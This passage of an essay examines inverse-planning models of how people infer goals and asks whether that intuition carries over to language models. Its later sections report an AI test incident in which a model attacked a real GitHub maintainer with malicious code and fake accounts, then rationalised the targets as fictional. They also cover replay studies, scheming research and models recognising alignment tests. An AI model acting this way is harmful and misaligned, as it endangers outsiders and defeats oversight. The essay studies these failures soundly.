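The best correlations are very high for psychology, but in the first task the last-move rule did almost as well as planning. The two agree on most paths, because an alien that is moving towards something usually wants it. The important cases are those where they disagree. In some mazes, the alien had gone round the wall although it could have used the gap, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning versions also favour A, but the last-move rule gives the two goals about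 the same probability because it ignores the earlier detour.

The third task distinguishes the versions much more clearly. People saw an alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square to reach its goal from several starting points, then judged how it would travel from a new one. They expected it to visit the square again, and were more confident when the detour was longer or they had seen it more often. Similarly, if a neighbour goes three streets out of her way every evening, the pattern suggests that she is stopping for something, though a single detour might be an accident.

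The version that allowed the goal to change worked best in the first two tasks, and the version that allowed a stop on the way worked best in the third. Baker and colleagues point out that in each task the version that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' movements, so people may use the same sort of inference to choose what kind of goal to look for. This is plausible, but it gives the observer even more to compute. The researchers also had to choose different values in each task for how erratic people took the aliens to be.

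The tasks left out much of what makes mindreading hard. The researchers told people that the dots were intelligent aliens, and in the first two tasks they marked the possible goals with letters. The model assumed that the aliens knew everything about their maze, so they could not have false beliefs about it. Baker and colleagues sketch how to include beliefs, but note that exact planning then becomes intractable. Their model also treats every mistake as random, as most later models do. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) criticises this practice because people make mistakes in their goals and plans as well as in single actions. For example, someone who drives to the office on a Saturday has made a mistake about where to go, not a series of random driving errors.

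The model's success is compatible with both theory and simulation, because an observer might apply a theory of rational action in reverse or run their own planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by measuring how observers plan for themselves and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others.

### Goals, or judgements about goals?

A sceptic can accept all these correlations and still argue that Baker and colleagues have formalised people's judgements about goals, not goals themselves. The correlations measure how closely the model matches people's ratings. They cannot show whether the ratings were correct, because the experimenters drew the aliens' paths and the aliens had no goals. A model can accurately predict a judgement that is wrong. For example, many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving, when in fact it travels straight.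 An equation could predict that expectation without describing how the ball moves. Baker and colleagues cite such research on everyday physics themselves, and suggest that people's model of one another may also be simpler than the truth.

However, the model does include an account of goal pursuit. To judge an alien, the observer needs P(actions | goal, surroundings), which states how something with a given goal would act. MacDermott and colleagues use the same kind of formula in MEG, with a similar number for how reliably the agent chooses well. They use it to measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, while Baker and colleagues use it to explain what an observer thinks. People also judge one another accurately enough for strangers to share a motorway at high speed, which would be very surprising if the assumption behind their judgements had little to do with how people act. Everyday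 physics is similarly useful despite its errors, since it is wrong about curved tubes but good enough for carrying a cup of tea.

How well this reply works depends on what one wants to formalise. If having a goal just means being predictable from the intentional stance, as Dennett thought, then a mathematical version of the stance provides most of a formal account. It isn't enough for someone who wants a definition based on a system's internal structure, because inverse planning would imply that a *Portia* spider plans its detours, the same mistake that human observers made.

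The formula can also be tested directly by checking whether it predicts what people do as well as it predicts what people think others will do. It may do so in a small maze, and Baker and colleagues suggest that humans evolved to find their way almost optimally. The match is worse elsewhere, since the Allais choices break the rules of expected utility that such planners follow, and players of the two-step task don't always plan. Baker and colleagues leave the comparison between intuitive psychology and the real causes of action to later work.

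Inverse planning is therefore best understood as a formal statement of people's assumption that others pursue their goals fairly efficiently. Stating this assumption is valuable because behaviour can't reveal a person's goals without some such assumption, and there is evidence that people use this one. It also weakens Ngo's contrast, since people can reason about others without mathematics while researchers describe that reasoning mathematically. But the researchers did this for a scene with only a dot, a wall and three letters. To do the same for the woman at the bus stop, they would first have to list everything she might want or believe, although the man beside her can understand her without such a list.

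## Does intuitive understanding of people carry over to neural networks?

The man at the bus stop can interpret the woman because she is a lot like him. People now apply the same ability to chatbots, and say that one "wants to help" or "thinks this is a test". Ngo's consolation is that people can reason about other agents without mathematics. This applies to neural networks only if people describe chatbots about as reliably as they describe each other.

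There is a decent argument that intuitive understanding of people carries over to language models. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text makes sense only in terms of people's reasons for acting. A character who has lost her keys looks for them, and a man who thinks the shop is shut stays at home. A network that predicts such text well must have picked up, in some form, how beliefs and goals lead to actions. Developers then train it to act as an assistant that explains its steps in the same terms. Everyday guesses about these models sometimes work. For example, GPT-OSS-20B went out of its way to get a useless key, and anyone who has played a few computer games could have guessed why.

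The opposite argument is that if people understand one another partly by simulation, using their own reactions as a guide, that method works only on things that react as they do. A language model can write "If I smelled smoke, I'd run for the exit" without ever having been frightened, because its training text contains many similar sentences. Speech was excellent evidence that a speaker was like us when only people could hold a conversation.

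People have long over-interpreted talking machines. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Some users confided in it as if it understood them. In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that, with language models, "the tendency of human interlocutors to impute meaning where there is none" can mislead researchers as well as the public (quoted in ACM Queue). ELIZA is a poor comparison for a current model, which can represent a rhyme internally several words before writing it, but it shows that even a simple program can trigger this tendency.

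Both sides can agree that a language model has learned how people talk about their reasons. They disagree about whether the reasons it gives are connected to its actions as a person's usually are. If a sincere man says it would be wrong to hurt a stranger, his friends expect him not to hurt one, and they are usually right. Training on human writing might reproduce this connection or only the words. Researchers can study this by comparing what a model writes about an action with whether it takes that action.

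### Guessing what a model can do

People's guesses about a model's abilities are easier to check than their guesses about its goals. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a few of a model's answers to judge what else it can do. They collected 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. A program could predict these inferences, which suggests that people generalise in a consistent way, but the models' actual performance didn't fit that pattern well. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

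An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model makes such obvious mistakes that people trust it with only 10 questions out of 100, and it gets 9 of them right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with all 100, and it gets 85 right. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the weak model scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the strong one scores 85 − 15 = 70. If a wrong answer loses 10 points instead, the weak model scores 9 − 10 = −1 and the strong one scores 85 − 150 = −65.

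This way of generalising works better on people, because they learn things in roughly the same order. Someone who can solve a differential equation can nearly always add fractions. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but that doesn't by itself mean their strengths and weaknesses follow a human pattern.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

Goals are harder to check because there is no known correct answer to compare against. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on whether AI systems scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They found that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

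The ape research shows how an anecdote can mislead. The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videotapes of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied signs his teachers had just made. Similarly, a language model that seems to plot against its users in a transcript may have a plan, or it may be continuing the text in the style of the many stories about plotting machines.

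This comparison doesn't show that claims about scheming are false. Terrace undermined the claims about Nim by examining the tapes, and a general warning against sentimentality wouldn't have been enough. Summerfield and colleagues also want the research to continue, but with better experiments. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A year later, AISI had to interpret an alarming transcript of its own.

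### What does ChatGPT want?

According to interpretationist views like Dennett's, a system has whatever beliefs and desires explain its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin by defending the opposing idea that a language model only transmits what people wrote, as a photocopier does. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human sentences it draws on. But the idea has trouble when a model makes up a name for something new, because no person has used that name for that thing. If the model had intentions of its own, they could explain what the name refers to.

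In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the problem into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that the models do well on the leading theories of representation, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman asked more narrowly in 2025 which desires an interpreter may ascribe to ChatGPT. Most conversations fit several candidates, such as wanting to help the user, to please the user or just to continue the text plausibly. Given a bad poem and asked for an opinion, a system that wanted to help would mention the faults, one that wanted to please would praise the poem, and one that wanted to continue the text would write whatever usually comes next in such conversations. An interpreter who has only seen ChatGPT respond to good poems can't tell which description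 is right, just as nobody could tell from the CoinRun network's training whether it was pursuing the coin.

### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well new models can hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the usual safeguards. AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those runs.

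Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst run. After failing with the intended methods, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. When the maintainer refused the code, the model created fake accounts to insist that it was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out. In its written reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them.

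If a human hacker had done this, people would consider explanations such as these:

- The hacker honestly thought the maintainer was fictional.
- The hacker knew the maintainer was real and didn't care.
- The hacker half knew, but found reasons to believe what was convenient.
- The hacker had put in so much work that they got carried away.

All four fit the transcript. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers were not yet sure to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

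Anthropic had already settled on an explanation too quickly in a similar case. In a separate exercise, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. In July, Anthropic explained this and two other incidents as cases where its models mistook real targets for part of a simulation. In September, it published a longer investigation and said it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. People often infer one another's beliefs this way, usually without harm.

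### Replaying the attack

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the work so far with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let some copies of the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so nobody was in danger. They asked other copies directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

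With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the rate had not dropped.

The honest mistake therefore explains very little. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Copies of the model that read the same summary gave the right answer when asked, which suggests that the model had taken the corrections in. In the PyPI case, Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only 1 per cent of its steps.

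Indifference explains more, because an indifferent person would also answer correctly and attack anyway. But when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs, so if it was indifferent to the victim, it must also have been fairly obedient. It is also unclear what a ruthless pursuer of the flag would gain by attacking someone outside the exercise, unless it still expected a machine on the simulated network to download the code. The replay resembles the devaluation test in that the researchers removed the apparent point of the attack and the model continued it. But the model kept working out new steps, so "habit" isn't quite the right word either.

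Järviniemi and colleagues favour the third explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90 per cent of its answers it mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took for bait planted by the designers, although plenty of real programmers keep such a file. In 17 per cent it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer had to be invented. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them supported carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't account for the errors.

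Everyday psychology helps us recognise this pattern, because people also explain away bad news. But people who rationalise are usually protecting their self-respect or avoiding guilt, and nothing in the experiments suggests that Mythos 5 was doing either. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence for this indirect because they had no access to the details of the training.

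There is also good evidence that the model got carried away. Infobae reports that in Anthropic's replays of the July attack, a warning about harm to real people cut the share of runs in which the model began the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2 per cent of runs, or 5 per cent if the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. In the PyPI case, Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three turns since. People get carried away too, but few would forget a clear instruction after three more steps. We could guess from our intuitions about people that momentum matters, but not how fast it builds up in a model.

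### What the replays leave open

A jury has to guess what a human hacker would have done with different information, because nobody can send the hacker back to the same minute 25 times to find out. With the model, replays made it possible to measure this. They also show that "hypocrite" is a misleading word for the model. A hypocrite says one thing and does another, but here one copy gave the answer and a different copy carried out the attack. Anthropic came closer to testing for hypocrisy in the PyPI case, where researchers asked copies that admitted their actions might do real harm why they were continuing. In 56 per cent of cases the copy withdrew the admission, and in 7 per cent it stopped or did less.

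The results depend somewhat on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The researchers also used another language model to classify the answers and actions, and they counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

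A larger test shows how easily good behaviour can give a false impression of a model's character. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, but Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 never did. The later Anthropic models were also much more likely to remark that someone might be testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better if it believed the results it was receiving were real, since it stated in 89 per cent of runs that they were fake.

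The models' reasons for holding back may be more informative. When Mythos 5 didn't attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an email account. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. People consider this difference important when comparing two people who have both behaved well. Researchers could test whether it matters in the models by removing the obstacles, which should make Mythos 5 attack more often but have little effect on how often Opus 5 does.

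### Reading beliefs from the inside

All of these explanations refer to what the model believed or wanted, but so far the only evidence is its words and actions. Chalmers, a philosopher, argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to read such attitudes from a system's internal mechanisms. By attitudes he means beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence about something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. His ideal is thought logging, in which a system would record all its relevant attitudes over time. A thought log for Mythos 5 would show how confident it was at each step that the maintainer was a real person. Researchers could then tell whether it was lying, with its confidence staying high while it wrote about "personas", or deceiving itself, with its confidence falling whenever the truth became inconvenient.

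No current method comes close to this. Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. Other tools break a network's activity into many features without anyone choosing them first, but an active feature for "real person" doesn't show whether the model believes that the maintainer is real, doubts it or is merely considering the question. Arghal and colleagues describe their work on the grid as an application of Chalmers's idea. The grid made the task easier because they could compare the probe's output for each square with what the square actually contained.

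Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations in the PyPI case. One of its tools translates activations into a paragraph of English, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. But the first tool's translations can contain false information, and Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, although both had misled the company in July.

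### Judging risk without measuring goals

Companies and their critics have to judge how dangerous a model is before they have a log of its thoughts. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted copy of one of Anthropic's risk reports. In October, it reviewed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the October review as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but it considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

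METR reached this judgement without a formal measure of goals by relying on the models' limited abilities. Whatever the models were aiming at, they probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe. The judgement therefore gives little support to Ngo's view that people can manage without a formal measure. The argument from limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable, and once it fails, someone will have to judge what the models are aiming at.

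### Everyday words as hypotheses

The AISI case suggests that researchers can reasonably draw hypotheses from everyday psychology and test them with experiments. The AISI researchers added clarifications to the summary because it was natural to wonder whether the model had made an honest mistake. They looked for one-sided reasoning because people are familiar with rationalisation. Researchers studying *Portia* spiders tested their idea about planning in the same way.

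Formal measures can help test explanations of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model in an exercise attacks every target that seems useful, half of them real people and half fictional. One observer says it wants to hurt people, and another says it wants to finish the exercise. MEG could not have proposed either goal, but it can compare them. It would score the second higher, because that goal predicts every attack, while the first predicts only the attacks on real people. The result in this invented case agrees with Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task and no goal of its own.

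This approach tests only the explanations that somebody thinks of, and a network may work in ways that people have no everyday word for. Anthropic, for example, had to borrow "momentum" from physics. Even when the tests support a word, it can imply more than they showed, as "motivated reasoning" does if it leads readers to imagine a guilty conscience. The experiments also work only while models treat a staged situation as they would a real one. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model often concluded that its surroundings were simulated.
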